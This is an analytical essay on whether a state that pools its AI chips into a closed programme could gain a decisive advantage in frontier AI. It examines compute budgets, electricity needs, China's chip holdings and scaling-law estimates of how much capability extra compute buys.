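# Would a state with large compute and little public access gain a decisive advantage in frontier AI?

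## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Private companies build most of the world's strongest AI models and sell access to them. Some analysts argue that a government could overtake those companies by gathering its country's AI chips into one programme closed to the public, and that the resulting models would let it dominate rival states. The argument applies to any state with enough chips, money and electricity to try, currently mainly the United States and China.

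The idea entered official US debate in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes ten key recommendations, the first of which is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a stricter standard.

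All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It names two specific actions: funded multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating" for AI-related goods, which would put the project's orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. Neither action would nationalise a company or withdraw a model from the public. Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, read the recommendation as a call for a centralised, state-led effort that coordinates private firms. They note that Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed such calls in July 2025.

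Secrecy is much more prominent in a forecast published a few months before the commission reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few more leaps in capability to persuade scientists and officials that AGI is close. He then expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

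Aschenbrenner supports his main claim by arguing that no private company can keep its models safe from Chinese espionage, that chief executives should not command what will amount to a weapon, and that competition would push companies to neglect safety. He also wants the United States to have a clear lead over authoritarian states when superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) arrives. He describes the claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, although he also calls the project the only sane option.

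*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set up and secure such an effort, credits his essay with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. The study draws on 12 months of work and more than 100 interviews. A state could launch a project of this kind and gain only a brief lead, or none, so the claim that it would gain a decisive one needs its own premises.

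### Compute, training runs and models

Compute is the computing work available for building and running AI models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 (a one followed by 15 zeros) operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that capacity for 100 days, deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

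A training run is the single large computation in which a model learns from data. It produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more compute with each use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more. He considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030.

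Belfield defines frontier AI as the general-purpose models trained with the most compute so far. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines frontier models by performance, as the most capable available at a given time. The two definitions usually cover the same models, but a developer with better methods might train the most capable model with less compute. The performance definition suits the claim better, because a state would gain nothing from a model trained with more compute that was no more capable.

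Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute combines it with the raw amount:

effective compute = compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Effective compute counts improvements in methods as extra compute. If new methods reach an old result with a quarter of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses them counts as 4 × 10^25, and a rival using the old methods needs four times the compute to match it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers effective compute a better guide to capability than the compute of the main training stage alone. When she wrote, AI companies already used it in their safety rules, under which OpenAI was to run new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

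### What "little public access" can mean

A government can withhold three things. It can offer no public product, meaning no chatbot or API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). It can keep the weights private, so that outsiders cannot download the model and run it themselves. It can leave its methods unpublished, including the code, the training data and the techniques.

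Ordinary usage blurs the distinction between withholding a product, its weights and the methods behind it. The USCC glossary defines a "closed" model as one that users can reach only through the developer's interface or an approved API, so ChatGPT counts as closed even though it has a huge number of users. In this argument, a closed programme is one that withholds all three.

A state could also withhold only the weights, while running a public chatbot and describing its training in papers. Or it could release a model with open weights, which anyone may download and run, and withhold only the training data and techniques. This is why the glossary separates open models from open-source ones, whose developers also share code and training data. A state could also publish the weights and methods but run no service, though this would restrict very little, since any company with enough chips could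 then offer the model to the public.

The choice matters because each kind of access helps rivals in a different way. They can collect answers from a public product and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. Anyone who has the weights has the model itself, and published methods let a rival with enough compute build a similar one. Releasing weights can also be a strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China uses state policy and capital to promote open-weight models in order to expand global dependence.

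A model closed to the public may still have many users inside government. Kwon and Jensen, for instance, want the US Army to use AI agents in supply, protection and planning. Each user takes up computing time and adds another place from which secrets might leak. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a thief could steal the weights of a model used only internally, or that its developers could misuse it.

The restriction also need not be permanent. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, while the government reserves military uses for itself. He also expects open models to continue, a couple of years behind the frontier.

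### Degrees of government control

Most of the proposals involve less than the full state ownership that the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests, and they differ in what the government controls.

The arrangement with the least state involvement is a public-private partnership, in which companies keep their staff and property while the state supplies money, security and some direction. Belfield proposes one that the United States would lead with its allies. He prefers it to projects run by large technology companies and to purely national ones because he thinks it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse.

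Requisitioning chips gives a government more power over a single input. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. A government that used the law to take over enough computing resources might in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project. She adds that lawyers and officials dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

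Aschenbrenner mainly has in mind a centralised project without formal nationalisation. He imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government, with a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would continue to exist, but the state would set the goal and control the security. Under outright state ownership, the laboratories would become state property and their researchers state employees.

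The claim requires a government that can direct a very large share of the chips and decide who uses the models, with or without formal ownership. A strong joint venture might give it both powers, but a loose partnership might leave each company free to use its chips for its own customers.

### Four outcomes, from a head start to domination

People who speak of "winning" the AI race may mean any of four things.

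A state has a temporary capability lead if its models are better than anyone else's for a while and rivals then catch up. It has a lasting lead if rivals keep trying to catch up but do not succeed over many years. Both terms describe a lead in models, which may or may not bring wealth or military strength.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer restore the balance. In RAND's account, the lead reinforces itself through capabilities, use in the real economy and reinvestment, so a state that kept its models out of the economy would need some substitute for commercial use. A Substack essay with the same title distinguishes this from merely being ahead by whether the gap is growing or shrinking. If the leader is twice as productive as its rival today, the ratio could fall back towards one, stay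 at two, or rise to three and then five. Only a rising ratio fits the definition, and only if the rival cannot reverse it.

The strongest outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The Substack essay paraphrases this as capabilities so far ahead that their holder could stop others from catching up and permanently shape the future according to its own values. A state might have such an advantage without using it to conquer anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, wants a government project to plan how to use its lead without violence while leaving adversaries their sovereignty, though she concedes that this may be impossible.

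The claim that a closed programme would let a state dominate its rivals assumes that the state would gain at least a decisive economic advantage and, in the claim's full form, a decisive strategic one. Having a better model for a year is not enough by itself, but it could be if the state used that year to gain a permanent strategic advantage, even if its lead in models did not last. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on this possibility in his essay, where he describes a lead of mere months as "potentially decisive in military conflict".

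### The argument in seven premises

Neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner sets the argument out as a formal proof. Put as a chain, it has seven premises:

1. The state can gather more compute than any rival. The rivals include other governments and also foreign companies, and the compute has to be available to the programme, not merely present in the country.

2. Extra compute yields much better models. The support for this comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers give them more compute and data. Belfield makes the same assumption for his own proposals, and accepts that they would lose much of their appeal if scaling failed or algorithms improved greatly.

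3. Withholding access gains more than it costs. A closed programme can put chips that would have served customers to work on research, and it gives rivals less to copy. It also gives up revenue and whatever developers learn from a large public.

4. A government would use the compute well. Aschenbrenner himself calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question. He recalls that after officials set up a uranium committee in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and that Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard blamed the authorities for at least a year's delay.

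5. Rivals cannot catch up by better algorithms or by copying. This has to cover independent discovery, distillation and outright theft, since a rival needs only one of them to succeed.

6. Safety work does not use up the lead. Making a model safe and reliably obedient to its developer's intentions may cost time, money or capability, a cost that researchers call the alignment tax. Aschenbrenner pictures officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because their safety tests look ambiguous while a rival is racing ahead.

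7. The lead lasts and turns into power. Better models have to give the state economic or military strength that its rivals cannot match or neutralise, and it has to get that strength before they recover.

The full claim requires all seven premises to be true, so it can be unlikely even when each premise looks likely. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative.

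The premises are also matters of degree, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is easiest to see in terms of time. Let D be the time a rival needs to match the leader's models, S the part of that time the leader spends on safety, and U the time the leader needs to turn its models into a decisive advantage. The leader succeeds only if D is greater than S + U. If the rival is 12 months behind and the leader spends four of those months on safety, the leader has eight left. That would be ample if a few months of superior cyber-operations could disarm an opponent, but far too short if the advantage depended on building factories and weapons.

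## How much compute a state could gather

A government that wanted a lead through compute would have to start with privately owned chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The combined power of government and university machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private machines grew 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the public sector's share of the performance of known systems at under 20 per cent, and the United States' share, across all owners, at about three-quarters.

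Newer data, which count chips rather than supercomputers, show ownership becoming still more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Governments are trying to add compute of their own. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, although the count does not measure their size. For now, a state programme at the frontier would have to buy, rent or requisition most of its compute.

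### An Apollo-sized budget, step by step

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that a US national project could manage by the end of 2027. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, they imagined a government that pools private AI resources and spends as heavily as the United States did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. They assumed ample money and political support, and considered only the limits set by chips and electricity.

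The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme peaked at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that a state spends the larger amount every year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. They start from the speed per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for counting AI compute, and assume that it improves by 30 per cent with each year's chips.

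| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hardware budget | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion |
| Three years' purchases, at first-year prices | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $779 billion |
| Rated speed, 16-bit arithmetic | × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Rated speed, 8-bit arithmetic | × 2 | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Speed achieved in training | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
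| A run of 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The doubling in the fourth row comes from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which is less precise but lets the chip do twice as many operations. The 0.4 is there because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and never reach their rated speed.

Berg and Ho's other estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. They multiply the company's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and write the hardware off over four years, which gives $99 billion of relevant hardware in the country. They then project revenue forward to get an average of about $230 billion a year for new hardware. The total comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips of any kind with the combined speed of 27 million H100s. They estimate that these chips, used together for 100 days, would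 deliver about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

They do not show that last multiplication, and it looks generous. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 27 million of them running for 100 days at 40 per cent of rated speed would deliver 1.9 × 10^29, close to the headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That figure is about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote (xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10^26) and 10,000 times GPT-4. On the existing trend of roughly fourfold growth a year, developers would have reached that size around the end of 2029, about two years later than the project.

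The two routes agree because, as Berg and Ho point out, the Apollo-sized budget is in line with what a simple extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue already implied for US customers. Even in July 2025, then, their imagined government was mainly putting the market's chips in one place and hardly outspending the market.

The estimate also assumes that a single run uses every chip for more than three months, which is not how developers work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, not final training runs. Berg and Ho warn that a jump of this size normally needs scaling experiments and trial runs, which take time, and suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they help less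 when one experiment depends on the results of another. A state that had gathered all 27 million chips by the end of 2027 might therefore still not be ready to use them on one model.

### The electricity is underestimated

Berg and Ho put the power needed for 27 million H100-equivalents at 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City's average demand. Their own inputs give a much larger number to begin with. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts a chip, and they add 10 per cent for cooling and other losses:

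27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW

Two assumptions reduce this by a factor of five. The first is that chips will do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, which roughly halves the total to 18.5 GW. The second is 40 per cent utilisation, which lowers it to 7.4 GW.

The efficiency assumption holds up fairly well, since a fleet of "H100-equivalents" bought by 2027 would consist of fewer, newer chips. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1,100 watts each, compared with 1,400 for an actual H100 including its share of the data centre's overhead. At OpenAI's ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 GW. If compute per watt improved by 40 per cent a year for two more years, they would need about 15 GW. Epoch derived the number of chips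 partly from the power capacity, so this is not an independent check, but it reports that an estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending is broadly similar.

Counting 40 per cent utilisation as 40 per cent power is much harder to defend. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. A chip that is moving data or waiting for another chip still draws a lot of power, and the site's power supply has to cover the peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes no such discount and puts a site's total draw at roughly twice the combined rated maximum of its chips. For the H100, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts, that again gives 1,400 watts per chip. A realistic requirement for the end of 2027 is therefore nearer 18 GW than 7 GW, and perhaps more.

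The difference undoes part of Berg and Ho's argument that power would not hold the project back. They compare 7.4 GW with the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but that capacity would cover less than half of 18.5 GW. However, they deliberately tested the hardest case, with every chip in one location, which training does not require.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies regularly exchange updates to stay synchronised. Newer methods reduce this communication by up to 500 times. However, the models that start-ups have trained this way over ordinary internet connections have only around 10 billion parameters and perform worse than others of their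 size, so the methods that communicate least may not work at 10^29 FLOP. A state could use a less extreme approach, connecting a few very large sites with the unused fibre-optic cable that already crosses the country.

The state would still need a source of electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts US data-centre capacity at 56 GW by the end of 2026, including data centres not used for AI. A programme drawing 18.5 GW would use about a third of that. The power may exist, but the programme would have to take much of it from other customers.

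### Companies now outspend the imagined project

Four companies together now invest three times the Apollo-sized budget in an ordinary year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) collects their guidance for 2026 as of the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, of which they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

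Not all of this spending goes on AI, and US companies often build abroad. But these four would match $244 billion if only a third of the total went to AI data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's May newsletter on frontier labs forecasts that worldwide AI investment will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of US GDP, compared with a peak of 0.8 per cent for the Apollo programme.

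The world's developers and cloud companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five largest US owners held around 14 million of them. The world total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If the five companies' holdings doubled in 2026, they would reach 28 million by the end of the year and pass Berg and Ho's 27 million a year early, without a national project.

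Government funding could make a difference if private investors pulled back. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes a record fall in Alphabet's shares after its October results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash in the quarter than they took in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that the big data-centre builders will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. A government can keep spending through a slump that would force a company to stop. In a boom, it would mostly be using its extra money to bid against the same companies for the same chips.

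Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out such price effects. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is buying by just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. A state spending another $244 billion a year should expect to get fewer chips per dollar than the table above assumes. Berg and Ho also suggest that a war, for instance over Taiwan, might prompt the project. Nvidia might then be unable to supply the hardware when the state most wanted it.

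### What pooling the chips would add

If the state adds little money beyond what the market provides, its main contribution is to pool existing compute. Berg and Ho calculate that putting US computing resources under one organisation would give it 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest existing project, even without new power stations. They equate this to about one year of ordinary growth.

Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's is 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the medians add up to 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's total. Merging these five leading laboratories would therefore fall slightly short of Berg and Ho's factor.

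To gather more, the state has to take compute that the laboratories do not use. The five big US owners' 14 million would be 8 times OpenAI's share, or about 6.5 times if a fifth of the chips were not yet installed. But the owners already use that compute to choose which advertisements and posts to show, run other companies' models and serve thousands of cloud customers. Whether consolidation yields a factor of 3.5 or 8 depends mostly on how much of this work a government is willing to interrupt.

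The gain also comes only once. After the merger, the programme can grow no faster than chip production, whereas OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, partly by taking a bigger share of the market. If that continues, much of the consolidation will happen through the market anyway. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of world compute, grow a third faster than the total and hold about 80 per cent within five years. Once a single company has 40 per cent, pooling all the world's compute would give only 2.5 times as much.

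A state can also use its legal authority to secure electricity. Berg and Ho would use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's generator orders and requisition power from nearby plants. They note that officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. A company facing a five-year wait for a large power station cannot do this.

### China has the buildings but not the chips

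China's government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing, in EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second). The total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 at the end of that year, 1,882 in March 2026, 2,185 in June and 2,592 in September. The March and June figures are on Chinese government websites, in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and a report by Xinhua (2026). The other official figures come from press reports, in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026).

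The June figure of 2,185 EFLOPS converts to about 2.2 million H100s, because Xinhua specifies 16-bit arithmetic and an H100 performs about 10^15 such operations a second. This number is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's count, which rates chips by their 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100 in the simple conversion and only half of one in Epoch's. The Chinese total also covers the country's capacity, while Epoch counts chips sold to Chinese companies and leaves out smuggled ones. Both rely on rated speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice.

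The simple conversion gives about 1.6 million for the end of 2025, but Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reports 1.16 million, from a *New York Times* analysis based on estimates by Epoch AI and others. Chinese counts also conflict. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites an industry forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, but the ministry's count had already passed that level in September.

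The safest way to compare China and the United States is to use the same method for both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25 per cent.

A lack of buildings or electricity does not explain the gap. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China, more than 40 per cent of the US figure, with another 20 GW under way on a known schedule. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. If anything, China has too many sites of the wrong kind. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes small towns competing for data centres, including one with a 100-billion-yuan plan for a barren island, and reports that experts fear overbuilding. Everlyn and colleagues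 find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and attribute both to an industry that developed to serve many small customers. They also warn that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

In June 2026, 71.4 per cent of the racks in China's computing facilities had equipment installed, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An English report in Global Times calls this figure the "utilization rate", but the Chinese term in Xinhua's report, 上架率, refers to the share of racks filled, not how much the equipment is used. The figure seems to contradict accounts of empty data halls, but it covers all computing facilities and counts a rack full of idle chips as occupied.

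### A national grid is not a national project

China is building a national computing grid that could help it pool its chips, but moving work freely between providers could take one or two decades. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports the plan as Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, presented it in July. The current stage, about 70 per cent complete, is to list the country's computing resources in one database that updates in real time. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants.

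A state can't necessarily direct the chips it has on record. At the end of 2025 the national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, 7 per cent of the official total. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report from the state research academy CAICT, lists mixed chip types in different regions, network bottlenecks, and mismatched supply and demand as growing constraints. These would hamper a single large training run more than they would hamper many small jobs. The grid is also meant to make computing as easy to buy as electricity, which is close to the opposite of a closed programme.

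The Chinese government could requisition chips without waiting for the grid to expand, and Everlyn and colleagues estimate that state-owned telecoms carriers still own a third of data-centre capacity. A larger obstacle is the shortage of advanced chips to requisition. US export rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 notes that the rules still let those companies use such chips remotely. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that Washington loosened the rules early in 2026 to allow limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that weeks later Beijing authorised the developer DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best chip.

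Chinese chip production does not yet fill the gap. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but judges that smuggling cannot supply the millions needed to close the gap. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western clouds. This is useful to ByteDance but of doubtful value to a secret state programme, because foreigners would own the machines it trained on and could switch them off.

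Beijing's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, with some clusters of up to 100,000 chips. The ministry plans to invest 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) in information infrastructure over five years. That is about $107 billion a year for all such infrastructure, including data centres and networks, and less than half of Berg and Ho's hypothetical budget.

### Concentrating a smaller total

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China tries to make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them. Its government brings the country's leading researchers together and sends most new AI chips to one secure site, but the Chinese effort still trails the leading US company because it started with far fewer chips. The scenario is fiction, not evidence, but a similar calculation is possible with real chip holdings.

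If China had merged every AI chip its companies owned at the end of 2025, the programme would have had an estimated 1.16 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic and two-thirds as many as OpenAI. But OpenAI had around a billion users, and Epoch AI reports that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving them and research. A Chinese programme that served nobody could have put all 1.16 million into research, compared with roughly 0.87 million at OpenAI. On paper, pooling the chips and withholding public access would together have given China more research compute than the best-supplied US laboratory.

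This result depends on taking every chip from companies such as ByteDance, whose chatbot has 345 million monthly users, and on getting a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware to work as one machine. It also would not have lasted long, because OpenAI's compute was quadrupling each year. Above all, it compares a whole country with one company. If the United States had responded by pooling the 14 million H100-equivalents of its five largest owners, it would have had 12 times as much compute.

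## How much capability extra compute buys

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling US chips would give one programme 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest existing project. Scaling laws give an estimate of how much the extra compute would improve its models.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss. The model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. As compute grows, the average loss falls along a power law towards a floor, which exists because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The loss above the floor is called the reducible error.

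### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D. E is the lowest loss the formula allows, A/N^a is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the error from having too little training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The formula is named after a 70-billion-parameter model that the research team built based on its findings.

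Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated those constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed about 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The DeepMind team had averaged errors across the data points instead of adding them up, which made its fitting software stop too early, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error in the published version. The original constants imply that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio that the DeepMind team used for Chinchilla.

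The general recommendation to increase model size and training text together has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but that the ambiguity hardly affects the main results.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against the amount of training text. With the best balance, both error terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With the original exponents, that power is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.15. Five times the compute therefore removes 22 per cent of the reducible error.

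| Compute multiple | Example | Error removed, original exponents | Error removed, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Five leading laboratories merged, against OpenAI alone | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | Upper end of Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling | 22% | 25% |
| 8 | Chips of the five largest US owners, against OpenAI's | 27% | 31% |
| 12 | The same chips, against all those of Chinese companies | 32% | 36% |
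| 20 | A larger jump, for comparison | 37% | 41% |

With the original exponents, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. With the refit, it takes about 50 times the compute.

The improvement looks even smaller as a share of total loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a simplified version of the formula with compute as the only variable: L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this gives a loss of 1.80, of which only 0.10 is reducible. A run five times larger would lower the total to 1.78.

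These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested the effect of such extrapolation on four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, then compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the largest run. The predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference comes from poor fitting, which better software can fix. But in an artificial example where both curves came within 1 per cent of the best possible fit, the predictions still differed by a factor of 75.

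Berg and Ho's 500-fold jump would extrapolate the formula even further, which is another reason for the trial runs they say such a jump normally needs.

### Why lower error does not translate directly into skills

Even with a reliable forecast of loss, we would not know what the model could do. Fogelson and colleagues give a simple account of how the two are related. They assume that the model must get all T tokens of an answer right and that each token is an independent draw. Its accuracy is then roughly e^(−LT), where L is now the reducible error per token.

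If LT is 3, the model gets 5 per cent of answers right, and removing 22 per cent of the error raises that to about 10 per cent. If LT is 1, the same reduction raises accuracy from 37 to 46 per cent. If LT is 0.1, accuracy rises by two points, from about 90.5 to 92.5 per cent. Extra compute therefore improves accuracy most on tasks that a model can already partly do, and very little on those it has nearly mastered or cannot begin.

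Accuracy on a fixed test is only one measure of capability. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. If one mistake ruins a task, the number of steps a model can manage is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Cutting that error rate by 22 per cent therefore makes manageable tasks about 28 per cent longer, whatever the initial error rate.

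Average loss can also hide important skills. Gundlach and colleagues point out that very few tokens in ordinary text involve elementary arithmetic, but that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. A tiny fall in average loss might therefore mean that a model has learned to add.

### The case that compute decides the frontier

The most detailed statistical case for compute relies on test scores, which avoid some of these problems. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates the log-odds of each score (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong) to the model's training compute, release period and developer. Any advantage a developer still has after accounting for compute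 and release period is its "secret sauce", meaning private methods, data or engineering skill.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, enough to take it from 50 to 69 per cent. Improvements in methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period. Some developers needed as little as 1/61 of the compute that small developers needed to reach the same score. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

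The compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold, much more than any of these factors. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Across all 809 models, by contrast, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores.

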